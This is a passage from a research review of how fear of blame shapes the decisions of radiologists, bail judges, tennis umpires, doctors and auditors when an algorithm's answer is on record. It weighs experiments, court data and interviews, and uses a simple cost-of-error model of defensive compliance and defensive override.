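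The team's closest evidence about radiologists themselves comes from an earlier experiment. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the others, the radiologists saw results they believed came from real AI programs, but the researchers had made them up, and 12 were wrong. The researchers told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would be deleted, and in another that they would stay in the patient's file. They excluded one radiologist who had doubted the cover story.

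| How often the radiologists were wrong | No AI | Wrong AI result, to be deleted | Wrong AI result, kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up for a healthy patient (8 images) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| No follow-up for a patient with cancer (4 images) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the AI result on file significantly increased unnecessary follow-ups, by 5.5 percentage points. This is consistent with Bernstein and colleagues' assumption that agreeing with an AI result on record is the legally safe option. But the effect was small, equal to about two of the 40 decisions that five radiologists make when each reads eight images. The increase in missed cancers was not statistically significant. Most of the harm occurred even when the radiologists expected that the result would not be kept, which suggests that automation bias had a much larger effect than fear of the record. The experiment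 may understate that fear, because nobody in it could be sued.

Radiologists who use such tools at work have mixed views about overruling them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a brain-bleed tool. About a third (21) felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, and one wrote that it could "frame" them. But only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable, so many of them presumably overrule it often despite any legal worries. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of a chest X-ray tool in Britain's National Health Service, some radiologists were at first wary of disagreeing with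 the software but soon became comfortable doing so.

Radiologists' fear of lawsuits may depend partly on whether the AI's findings are kept. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store those findings with the images. Any lawyer who later requests the file can then see a flag that the radiologist dismissed.

### Does a second read protect the patient?

In the follow-up experiment, the second read improved the radiologist's chances in court but didn't help the patient. The radiologist made the same mistake both times, and the patient suffered the same brain damage.

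A second read might still help real patients. Carey reports that the researchers expect a first look without AI to reduce automation bias and so, presumably, improve accuracy. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, where people answered before seeing the AI's result, wrong feedback did comparatively little damage. But a radiologist who has already decided a scan is normal may be slower to accept a correct flag. Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that the question needs more research, ideally with radiologists reading the same cases under different arrangements.

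Reading twice also takes longer, and neither juror study measured how much longer. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad, told Carey that an average radiologist can expect at least one malpractice claim for every 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years. If a second read added one minute to each study, the extra work would come to nearly 1,700 hours per claim, and many of those claims wouldn't involve a rejected AI flag. That much time is hard to justify just to protect radiologists in court, so the case for double reading depends on whether it prevents missed diagnoses.

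Doctors could limit the extra work to cases of disagreement. vRad uses the AI's result only after the radiologist has signed the report. Software compares the two, and if they conflict, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. This keeps the first reading independent, but a stroke patient could already have received t-PA by the time the report is corrected. The process also creates a record that the AI's result conflicted with the report and that a colleague questioned it. The Brown experiments don't show how jurors would react to that record.

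### Who else controlled the outcome

The missed bleed is at most a partial fit for the three-part test. The radiologist had the scan, a correct warning and the authority to act on it, which is far more power than the operators at Three Mile Island had. But that power was limited by the tool, which may raise as many false alarms as true ones, and by the time available for each scan during the shift. As in the chemotherapy experiments, participants could judge only the doctor, so the results can't show who would get most of the blame.

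The developer and the hospital also had considerable control. A developer can make a tool more cautious, so that it misses fewer bleeds but raises more false alarms. A hospital or radiology practice chooses the tool, decides whether to measure its local error rate, and usually decides whether radiologists see the AI's result before or after their own first reading. That last decision changed the share of mock jurors siding with the patient by 22 points. A workflow that somebody else designed could therefore determine whether a radiologist is found negligent.

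## Bail judges and tennis umpires: deciding with a machine's answer on record

The mock-juror studies measured how outsiders judge a professional who disagreed with a machine, but did not test whether professionals who expect that judgment decide differently. Bail judges and tennis umpires provide better evidence, because courts and tournaments have recorded thousands of their decisions alongside the machine's answer. These officials worry less about malpractice suits than about a bad headline, a lost election or an angry crowd.

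### When following the machine is the cheaper choice

Suppose an expert has to choose between a machine's answer and their own, and one of the two is right. The expert thinks the machine is right with probability p. The expert faces no penalty for being right, a penalty of F for being wrong after following the machine, and a penalty of O for being wrong after overruling it. These penalties can include damages, an investigation, bad press or embarrassment, and they account for the chance that nobody notices the mistake.

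An expert who follows the machine is wrong with probability 1 − p, so following has an expected loss of (1 − p)F. Overruling has an expected loss of pO. Following therefore has the lower expected loss when (1 − p)F is less than pO, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + O).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the expert picks the answer that is more likely to be right. If a mistake after overruling is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25. Radiologists may be in a similar position, since mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI flag. If a mistake after following is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75.

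| Costs | Follow if p is above | Choice at p = 0.3 | Chance of error | Choice at p = 0.7 | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = O | 0.5 | Overrule | 30% | Follow | 30% |
| O = 3F | 0.25 | Follow | **70%** | Follow | 30% |
| F = 3O | 0.75 | Overrule | 30% | Overrule | **70%** |

The first bold figure is defensive compliance, and the second is defensive override. In both, the expert knowingly picks the answer that is probably wrong, which produces 40 extra errors in every 100 such cases. The expert gains little from this. With O = 3F and p = 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7F for following the machine and 0.9F for overruling it. Following it therefore reduces the expert's expected penalty by less than a quarter but more than doubles the number of mistakes.

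Unequal penalties change the expert's choice only when the expert is fairly unsure. At p = 0.1 or p = 0.9, the expert makes the same choice in all three rows. The calculation also assumes that the expert's estimate of p is accurate. An expert who underrates the machine might make fewer mistakes under pressure to follow it.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) formalize this idea in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a judge either jails or releases a defendant, and each kind of mistake carries a loss, plus a penalty if the judge went against the algorithm's recommendation. Suppose wrongly jailing someone carries a loss of 1 unit and wrongly releasing someone carries a loss of 3. Without a recommendation, the judge releases anyone whose risk of misconduct is at most 1/(1 + 3), or 25 percent. If the algorithm recommends jail, and ignoring it adds 2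 units to the loss from a wrongful release, the limit drops to 1/(1 + 3 + 2), or about 17 percent. The judge now jails a defendant whose risk they put at 20 percent after taking the algorithm's information into account.

The penalty could come from an institution, such as when ignoring a recommendation triggers an audit or a public backlash. It could also be psychological, because people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains and may treat the recommended action as their starting point. Either way, judges in the model follow the algorithm too often and underuse what only they know about the case. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers could reduce this by having the algorithm withhold its recommendation when it is least certain.

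Their model penalizes only going against the algorithm, so it can produce defensive compliance but not defensive override. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), by contrast, presents a model in which doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate and too much when it is high.

### Kentucky adds a recommendation to the risk score

The effect of blame is hard to observe in practice because a recommendation usually comes with new information. A judge who hears that an algorithm rated a defendant dangerous may change their mind only because of that information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a setting in which the recommendation changed while the information stayed almost the same.

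When police in Kentucky arrest someone, a court officer phones a judge, who takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must post money to get out of jail. From March 2011, officers scored defendants with a fixed checklist of 12 questions, reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). For example, a pending case added seven points and a previous felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers could tell judges the risk level but did not give them the score.

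In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the risk scoring did not change. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

The legislature was asking judges to be much more lenient. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had granted release without money bail in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a recommendation that matched what judges were already doing would have covered only scores below 4, rather than below 14.

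To isolate the effect of the recommendation, she compared defendants on either side of the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is about as risky as someone with 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation. Judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient with defendants just below the cut-off than with those just above it. The recommendation explains only part of that gap, because defendants just below the cut-off were also labeled "moderate" instead of "high" and were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

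That figure may still be slightly too high. The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Correcting for the remaining cases puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since only 16 percent of defendants just above the cut-off received lenient bail, this is an increase of 30 to 40 percent. McKay's figure of 50 percent comes from an earlier draft.

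Judges still rejected the recommendation in most of these borderline cases. Among defendants with 13 points, the share who received lenient bail rose from 18 percent to about 28 percent, so roughly seven in ten still had to post money or stay in jail.

### Did the recommendation make mistakes less costly?

Albright argues that if a recommendation only informed judges about risk, it should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level. Her clearest example is people arrested for misdemeanors who had no points. Any judge could see that they were low risk, yet the share of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

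She argues that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can know whether a person who was jailed would have behaved well. Judges therefore have a reason to be harsh. A recommendation to release weakens that reason because, as she told McKay, after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". In the cost model, this reduces F, the cost of being wrong after following the recommendation, and so lowers the threshold for following it.

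The statistics fit this explanation, but the direct evidence for it is anecdotal. Albright cites a report that New York City judges routinely told their courts that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also cites a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting someone go after an algorithm had rated them high risk.

Several other explanations fit the same statistics. Judges may have thought the legislature had the right to set bail policy and followed its wishes without thinking about blame. Having to give a reason also made demanding money slightly more work, which could matter in a call that lasts a few minutes. Or judges may have treated the recommended decision as a default, as in the psychological version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Court records show what judges decided but not why, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

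The timing raises another doubt. In an earlier evaluation cited in Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges' use of the tool rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrators' support for it faded. The law presumably still gave judges the same cover, so pressure from administrators may explain part of the initial rise.

The comparison is fairly convincing. The law was about 150 pages long and also required police to stop making arrests for many minor offenses, but Albright excluded those offenses. The main weakness is that she had less than three months of data from before the law, so her estimate of the earlier gap at the cut-off is imprecise.

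### Judges describe the fear of a headline

Between July 2022 and July 2023, the sociologist Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in the United States about their motives. They made up 44 percent of the judges assigned to these hearings. Esthappan also interviewed prosecutors, defense lawyers and court officers.

Many of the judges worried about releasing someone who would go on to hurt another person. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Jones, described this as "your worst nightmare". In one county, judges had named a rule after the local newspaper. One of them defined the rule as "not wanting to end up in the newspaper tomorrow" because of today's decision.

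Risk scores gave judges some protection. Judge Hall admitted sometimes citing the score to justify a decision a victim opposed, such as not jailing a defendant. Many judges opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. When they departed from the score, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief reason. Judge Garcia disregarded a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack, and jailed a defendant with a low score who was charged with using a high-capacity gun magazine.

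Esthappan concludes that judges face a political risk if they release someone despite a high score and that person is rearrested, but no such risk if they are harsher than the score suggests. A low score therefore makes release politically safer for judges without making jail riskier.

The cost model shows why even a strong recommendation to release might have a limited effect. Suppose the judge's penalty for a bad release is 1, even when the algorithm recommended it, while the penalty for wrongly jailing someone is only 0.1 because nobody will find out. The judge then follows a recommendation to release only when at least 91 percent sure it is right (1/1.1). If the recommendation halves the penalty for a bad release, the threshold falls to 83 percent (0.5/0.6). More defendants go free, but the judge still jails many who would probably have behaved well. These numbers are invented, but the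 pattern resembles Kentucky, where judges became more lenient but still rejected most recommendations near the cut-off.

The interviews are good evidence that judges think about blame, but not of how much it changes their decisions, because judges described their own behavior and Esthappan did not systematically compare their accounts with case outcomes. Only two of the four courts had judges who stood for reelection, though judges elsewhere also worried about public criticism, especially where bail reform had become a political issue.

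### Are judges right to overrule the algorithm?

Pressure on judges to follow an algorithm will cause mistakes if they usually have good reasons for overruling it, and might prevent some if they don't. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) tested whether judges have good reasons, using a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. The judges overrode about 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain.

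The second figure is a problem for any theory that judges care only about visible mistakes, because releasing someone against the algorithm's advice is the decision most likely to embarrass them. Judges evidently see some harm in jailing people, and the law in that city directs them to release most defendants.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. To avoid confusing leniency with poor judgment, the researchers compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. They also had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which they could do because the court assigned cases almost at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

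On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have. The version published in 2025 reports the same split. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that the study covered only 62 judges, so the better group consists of about six people.

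For most of these judges, then, the cost model's assumption that experts estimate p accurately seems wrong. Suppose a judge thinks the algorithm has a 30 percent chance of being right in a certain kind of case, when it is right 70 percent of the time. If the judge follows it out of fear instead of overriding it, they will make 40 fewer mistakes in every 100 such cases. Defensive compliance could therefore reduce misconduct in this city overall. It would also discourage the few judges whose overrides are valuable, unless the court could tell who they were.

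Fear of blame may also make some judges' decisions worse. The less accurate judges became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which police had arrested an unrelated defendant, who was on release, for a serious violent crime. The more accurate judges largely ignored such cases. Angelova and colleagues found no sign that defendants had become more dangerous, and they interpret the change as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright suggests that it could also reflect fear of blame, since a shocking arrest draws attention to lenient judges and makes their next mistake more damaging to them.

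### Tennis umpires under Hawk-Eye review

A bail judge sees the algorithm's answer before deciding, whereas a tennis umpire made the call first and the machine then checked it. An umpire who wanted to avoid embarrassment therefore had to guess what the machine would show. The tennis arrangement is closer to vRad's system, which checks reports that radiologists have already signed.

Hawk-Eye uses six to ten cameras to calculate where a ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 millimeters. Some tournaments used it for television broadcasts before March 2006, when a top men's tournament first let players challenge calls. After a challenge, a large screen showed the crowd the ball's path. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the umpire was right.

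In *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025) compared 109 men's singles matches played without Hawk-Eye review with 589 played with it. Several officials judge the lines in each match, and the researchers assessed them as a team. They worked out the original calls by combining Hawk-Eye's data with records of players' challenges.

| Balls landing | What changed | Before review | Change with review |
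|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 mm of the line | Wrong calls | 13.9% | Down 1.1 points |
| Within 100 mm, after the serve | Wrong calls | 13.6% | Down 2.3 points |
| Within 20 mm, either side | Balls called in | 42.8% | Up 6.2 points |
| Within 20 mm, just out | Wrong calls | About 25% | Up 8.5 points |
| Within 20 mm, serves only | Wrong calls | 31.9% | Up 7.3 points |

The paper's headline finding that umpires made 8 percent fewer mistakes on close calls is based on the fall of 1.1 points. That fall is not statistically significant after adjusting for differences between points and matches. The improvement on shots after the serve is significant, and so is the increase in wrong calls on balls that landed just out. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in the type of mistake than for an overall improvement.

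Umpires had a good reason to prefer calling a close ball in. If they wrongly called it in and a player challenged, the point ended and the right player won it. If they wrongly called it out, they stopped a rally that could not be resumed. They then had to decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, which often infuriated one of the players.

To estimate how strongly umpires felt about this, Almog and colleagues first used the calls made before review to work out how much effort accuracy required, assuming that umpires disliked both kinds of mistake equally. They then calculated how much worse each mistake would have to feel to explain the calls made under review. By this estimate, wrongly calling a ball out felt 37 percent worse under review, while the dislike of wrongly calling one in did not change significantly. In the model, an umpire with these preferences would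 call a ball out only when at least 58 percent sure, instead of 50 percent.

The 37 percent comes from umpires' calls, not from asking them how they felt, and probably doesn't measure embarrassment alone. An umpire who cared only about fairness might also have leaned toward calling balls in, because review could completely fix a wrong "in" call. But players challenged only about 42 percent of those calls, so most of the mistakes stood.

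Some other explanations are less likely. A senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in, that the pool of them had stayed stable, and that the men's tour did not use Hawk-Eye to grade umpires in the first years. But the study had no comparison group of tournaments without review over the same period, so umpires may have been changing for some other reason. The shift also took more than a year to develop fully.

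In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's call on whether a pitch had passed through the strike zone. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine overturned 53.6 percent of 8,447 challenged calls. The zone umpires applied moved closer to the machine's than the trend of earlier seasons would predict. After an overturned call, umpires adjusted their later calls near the same edge of the zone, but the effect did not reliably last until the next game. The league also introduced a new definition of the strike zone that season, so umpires may partly have been learning a new rule. Baseball officials can usually correct a wrong call whichever way it went, so umpires have less reason than in tennis to prefer one kind of mistake.

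### More effort and a different choice of mistakes

The difference between serves and other shots suggests how blame can both improve and distort decisions. During a rally, the ball moves more slowly, but an official may have stopped paying full attention by the time it lands near the line. Greater fear of being overruled could make that official more alert. On a serve, officials already know when the ball is coming and roughly where it will land, so they can't pay much more attention. They may not be able to see a very close serve any better, but they can still choose which mistake to risk, and in these matches that choice increased the total number of mistakes.

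Hawk-Eye corrected many of the umpires' mistakes, so a wrong call did not always stand. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, said in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) that final decisions were "way better" than before. Most major tournaments have since let the machine make the calls. After Wimbledon decided to switch, the French Open was the only major that still relied on line judges, according to Front Office Sports.

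Doctors and auditors rarely have a system like Hawk-Eye to show whether they were right, so a bias toward one kind of mistake is harder for them to detect and correct. The people who write the rules also influence which mistakes professionals make. Kentucky's legislature changed judges' decisions by recommending release, and tennis's rules made one kind of wrong call more embarrassing than the other.

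## Doctors and auditors who must answer for AI-assisted judgments

Much of the evidence about doctors and auditors comes from interviews, surveys and small experiments, whereas researchers could study bail judges and umpires through thousands of recorded decisions. A doctor may say in an interview that they worry about blame, but that doesn't establish that the worry changed a diagnosis. Experiments can measure such a change, but they usually involve invented patients and no risk of a lawsuit.

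### What doctors say they fear

For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), Cooper, Haroon and colleagues interviewed 20 British clinicians, 13 of them general practitioners or trainees, about a hypothetical AI tool that would help choose a treatment for a patient with several long-term illnesses. Three clinicians worried about the legal consequences of not following the tool's recommendation. Two thought the tool could protect them by helping to document why they had chosen a treatment. One doctor would feel comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for the tool's mistakes.

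These small numbers include only those who raised the subject, and others might have agreed if asked. Eighteen of the 20 also had little or no experience with AI in health care. Sixteen insisted that an experienced clinician must oversee any decision the tool advised. Half worried that AI would be too defensive, as they thought existing automated services were. One described the computerized triage service sending a patient with a bump on the skin to the hospital for suspected meningitis. A doctor who followed a tool like that to be safe would be adding their own caution to what its designers had already built in.

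For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Stroud, Curtis and colleagues interviewed 42 physicians at one US health system, half of them psychiatrists and half family doctors. One psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. A family doctor imagined the reverse case, in which the tool flags a patient as a suicide risk, the doctor talks to the patient and sees no immediate danger, and the patient then dies. The record would show the AI's warning, as it did for the radiologist who dismissed a correct flag. Stroud and colleagues don't count how many physicians held each view, and they did the interviews in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

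A doctor can have both fears at once, and under the cost-of-error model they distort a choice only if one is stronger than the other. Evidence that doctors fear lawsuits therefore does not by itself show defensive compliance or defensive override.

The fear also seems to vary with seniority. In *Comparative analysis of perceptions on artificial intelligence in surgery*, a survey in Ireland, 71.1 percent of surgical trainees reported moderate to extreme concern about liability, while 64.3 percent of consultants, the senior surgeons, reported slight concern or none. Most respondents in each group thought several parties should share responsibility if AI contributed to a complication. Trainees may worry more because they have less standing to defend disagreeing with the AI. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions also misled inexperienced readers most, so fear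 and automation bias may both push less experienced doctors to defer to AI.

### A radiology department before and after AI

Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, followed a public hospital in Brisbane, Australia, as it introduced a tool that marks possible problems on chest CT scans. They conducted 43 interviews with radiologists, trainees and radiographers: 16 before the tool arrived, nine during the eight-week rollout and 18 afterward.

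Before the rollout, one trainee expected to use the tool because it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". During the rollout, a consultant described the legal expectation that "if presented, we must review everything". The department had hoped the tool would save time, but it produced many extra images, and by this reasoning a radiologist might later have to explain each one. One consultant began holding reports for a few hours before signing them, in case the AI's results arrived late and contained something new.

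But the radiologists did not always follow the tool's suggestions. It marked many harmless spots, including fecal matter in the bowel on one scan. One consultant usually ignored it, saying that reporting every "little dot" would produce a ten-page report nobody would read. Another wrote the report before looking at the AI's results and rarely changed anything afterward. Others found the tool useful as a final check on complicated scans. After the rollout, a trainee still didn't know whether the vendor or the radiologist would be liable for the software's mistakes.

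In this department, fear of blame seems to have had more effect on how much radiologists looked at and when they signed than on what they concluded. That may be because the tool was so often wrong. A radiologist can easily justify dismissing a flag from a tool everyone knows is unreliable, but might find that harder with a more reliable tool. Naicker and colleagues did not count how often radiologists overruled the tool, so these accounts can't show whether anyone's conclusions changed.

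Overruling an AI can make trouble for a doctor long before any lawsuit. For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine* (2025), Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson interviewed 22 people in the United States and Britain, most of them radiologists, radiation oncologists or researchers in radiology departments. A British radiologist had heard of a case in which a radiologist disagreed with an AI that had reported a brain bleed. A physician who had seen the AI's result insisted that the radiologist call a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night to confirm that there was no bleed. The story is secondhand, but it describes a burden that falls on radiologists who overrule the AI, even when they are right. Such a burden would push them toward the AI's answer even if courts punished wrongly following the AI and wrongly overruling it equally.

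Nearly everyone Ganesh and colleagues interviewed said that the clinician who uses an AI tool bears final responsibility for what happens to the patient. They agreed much less about who should check that the tool keeps working. One US radiologist described practices realizing that they had five tools and were "not really tracking quality for any of these". Another said their hospital lacked the resources to test its tools and trusted the vendors' figures. Ganesh and colleagues have good reason to see a risk of a moral crumple zone, since clinicians would answer for errors that nobody at the hospital is tracking.

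The evidence for defensive override among doctors comes mainly from their own reports. When a radiologist in Brisbane ignored a flag, the reason could have been good judgment, general distrust or fear of having to defend an unnecessary follow-up. Counting overrides would not reveal the motive. A researcher would have to find doctors who privately thought the AI was right and rejected its advice anyway, perhaps by asking for a confidential judgment first and then for the decision that goes on the record.

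### Four ways of assigning responsibility

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether doctors diagnose differently depending on who they are told is responsible. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. Excluding nine who failed attention checks left 24 in each group.

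Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. They gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating for each case, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the physician could keep or change the original answer; otherwise, the physician moved on to the next case.

Three of the groups first read a statement about how responsibility was divided between the physician and the AI's developers, and saw a matching prompt before finalizing their answers. The "full responsibility" group read that the physician was fully responsible, and the "equal responsibility" group read that the physician and the developers shared responsibility. The "dynamic responsibility" group saw reminders about responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received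 no statement.

| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.04 |

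The last column shows the gap between the physicians' confidence, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and their share of correct answers. Zero would mean that their confidence matched their accuracy. The equal-responsibility group was right about half the time and had by far the largest gap, almost certainly because its members were overconfident.

Physicians told they were fully responsible did no better than those who received no statement. The control group may have already assumed they were fully responsible, as nearly everyone interviewed by Ganesh and colleagues did. The confidence interval also includes gains and losses of almost nine points, so the result doesn't rule out an effect.

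Full responsibility did not make physicians more compliant either. They were less likely to agree with the AI or change their diagnoses than physicians in the equal and dynamic groups. If full responsibility led doctors to follow the AI to protect themselves, they should have been more likely to do both. But nobody in the experiment could be sued, and the statement assigned responsibility without attaching heavier consequences to one kind of mistake than the other. The experiment is therefore a better test of how responsibility affects care and attention than of defensive behavior.

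The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their answers about equally often, and all four groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate. Yet the dynamic group's final accuracy was 22 points higher than the equal group's, so it must have been better at choosing which answers to change, or what to change them to. Liu and Wu suggest that physicians who share responsibility may make less effort, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. They also don't report how often ChatGPT was right, so it is unclear how much anyone could have gained by following it.

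The reminders may have worked for a reason unrelated to responsibility. A message that appears at a disagreement prompts the physician to look again, and a message like "please check this case" might have helped just as much. Testing this would require a fifth group that saw a neutral message at the same moment. The physicians also knew which statement they had read, and those who kept seeing reminders may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to reconsider.

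Each group had 24 physicians who diagnosed ten cases each, and those in the dynamic group got about one more case right on average. The result is statistically solid for a study of this size, but it needs to be replicated before a hospital relies on it. Liu and Wu also warn that doctors might learn to ignore the reminders, since alerts tend to lose their effect when people see them all day.

### Requiring a signature

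Hospitals more commonly assign responsibility by requiring a signature. Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues tested the effect of such a requirement in *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), using a fictional tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants saw a prediction that a patient was at high risk. In some versions, they had to sign to acknowledge the prediction and confirm the preventive steps they planned. The researchers also varied whether the tool explained its prediction and whether it gave detailed treatment advice.

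Participants who had to sign felt a greater threat to their professional identity, which the researchers measured with statements such as that the tool "reduces my control over clinical decisions". In the main statistical model, requiring a signature raised this score by 0.34 points on a five-point scale. The simple correlation implies a smaller average difference of about 0.17 points. Most participants did not feel very threatened, and the average score was 1.9. Requiring a signature had no detectable effect on trust in the tool.

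This is weak evidence about practicing doctors, because 278 of the 292 participants were German medical students. Ackerhans and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone followed the advice, so the experiment can't show whether signing makes people more careful or more compliant. It does suggest that signing can make people feel they have lost control when researchers have made them formally responsible for the decision.

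### Auditors and the people who check them

Auditors examine whether a company's financial statements are accurate, and outside inspectors may later examine the auditors' work. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* notes that audit firms have invested millions of dollars in AI to help with difficult tasks, such as judging a company's estimate of what an asset is worth. The paper warns that auditors may be prone to "algorithm aversion", discounting a computer's advice more than identical advice from a person.

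Fear of inspectors may add to this. In *Enhancing Auditors' Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk*, Cao, Duh and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment with auditors from the Big Four, the world's largest accounting firms. The experiment involved data analytics rather than AI, but auditors had a similar worry that inspectors would second-guess the evidence it produced. The researchers prompted some auditors to adopt a "fixed mindset", the belief that people can't change their abilities, and others a "growth mindset", the belief that they can. A high risk of inspection made the fixed-mindset group rely on the analytics less and the growth-mindset group rely on it more.

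The first result looks like defensive override, since the auditors relied less on a tool when someone was more likely to question its use. It is stronger evidence than an interview because the researchers changed the risk of inspection and measured what the auditors did. But the auditors may also have come to doubt the tool itself. The second result shows that the same pressure can have the opposite effect, perhaps because auditors who think they can learn a new method see an inspection as a reason to master it.

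Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, compared figures that people use themselves with figures they report to others. They designed the experiment to resemble choices that managers and auditors face, but the participants were 410 online workers estimating the value of a house. Some would use the value to decide whether to sell, and others would report it on a loan application. Participants made a first estimate, saw one from an algorithm or a human real estate agent that was always 6 percent lower, and then gave a final estimate. Some also learned that 90 percent of the algorithm's or agent's estimates were accurate.

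Aghazadeh and colleagues measured how far people moved toward the advice, using a weight from 0 (they ignored it) to 1 (they adopted it completely). Without an accuracy rate, the average weight on the algorithm was 0.53 for the decision to sell and 0.72 for the reported figure. Someone whose first estimate was $400,000 would give a final answer of about $387,000 at the first weight and about $383,000 at the second.

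People therefore relied more on the algorithm when a loan officer would see the number. The researchers had not predicted this, but they suspected that an algorithm's estimate looks objective and is easier to defend. In a follow-up experiment, people whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate. The human agent's advice was just as low as the algorithm's, but its weight for the reported figure was only 0.58, which suggests that people weren't relying on the algorithm just because a lower value felt safer on a loan application.

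Learning that the adviser was 90 percent accurate raised the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice from 0.53 to 0.65 for the decision to sell, but made almost no difference for the reported figure (0.72 and 0.70). When the adviser was human, the same information raised the weight for the reported figure from 0.58 to 0.79. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who must justify a number pay more attention to the 10 percent of cases the algorithm gets wrong. The experiment put only mild pressure on participants, who rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.8 out of 7 when reporting and 3.4 when deciding whether to sell.

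These results seem to conflict with research on professionals. Aghazadeh and colleagues note that earlier studies of reported figures generally found that people discount an algorithm's advice relative to a human's, especially when inspection is likely. The difference may depend on what people expect the checker to want. An ordinary person may think an algorithm provides a good excuse, assuming that a loan officer will respect a computer's estimate, while an auditor may expect an inspector to ask how the computer arrived at its estimate, which would give the auditor something else to defend.

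### When accountability makes people check

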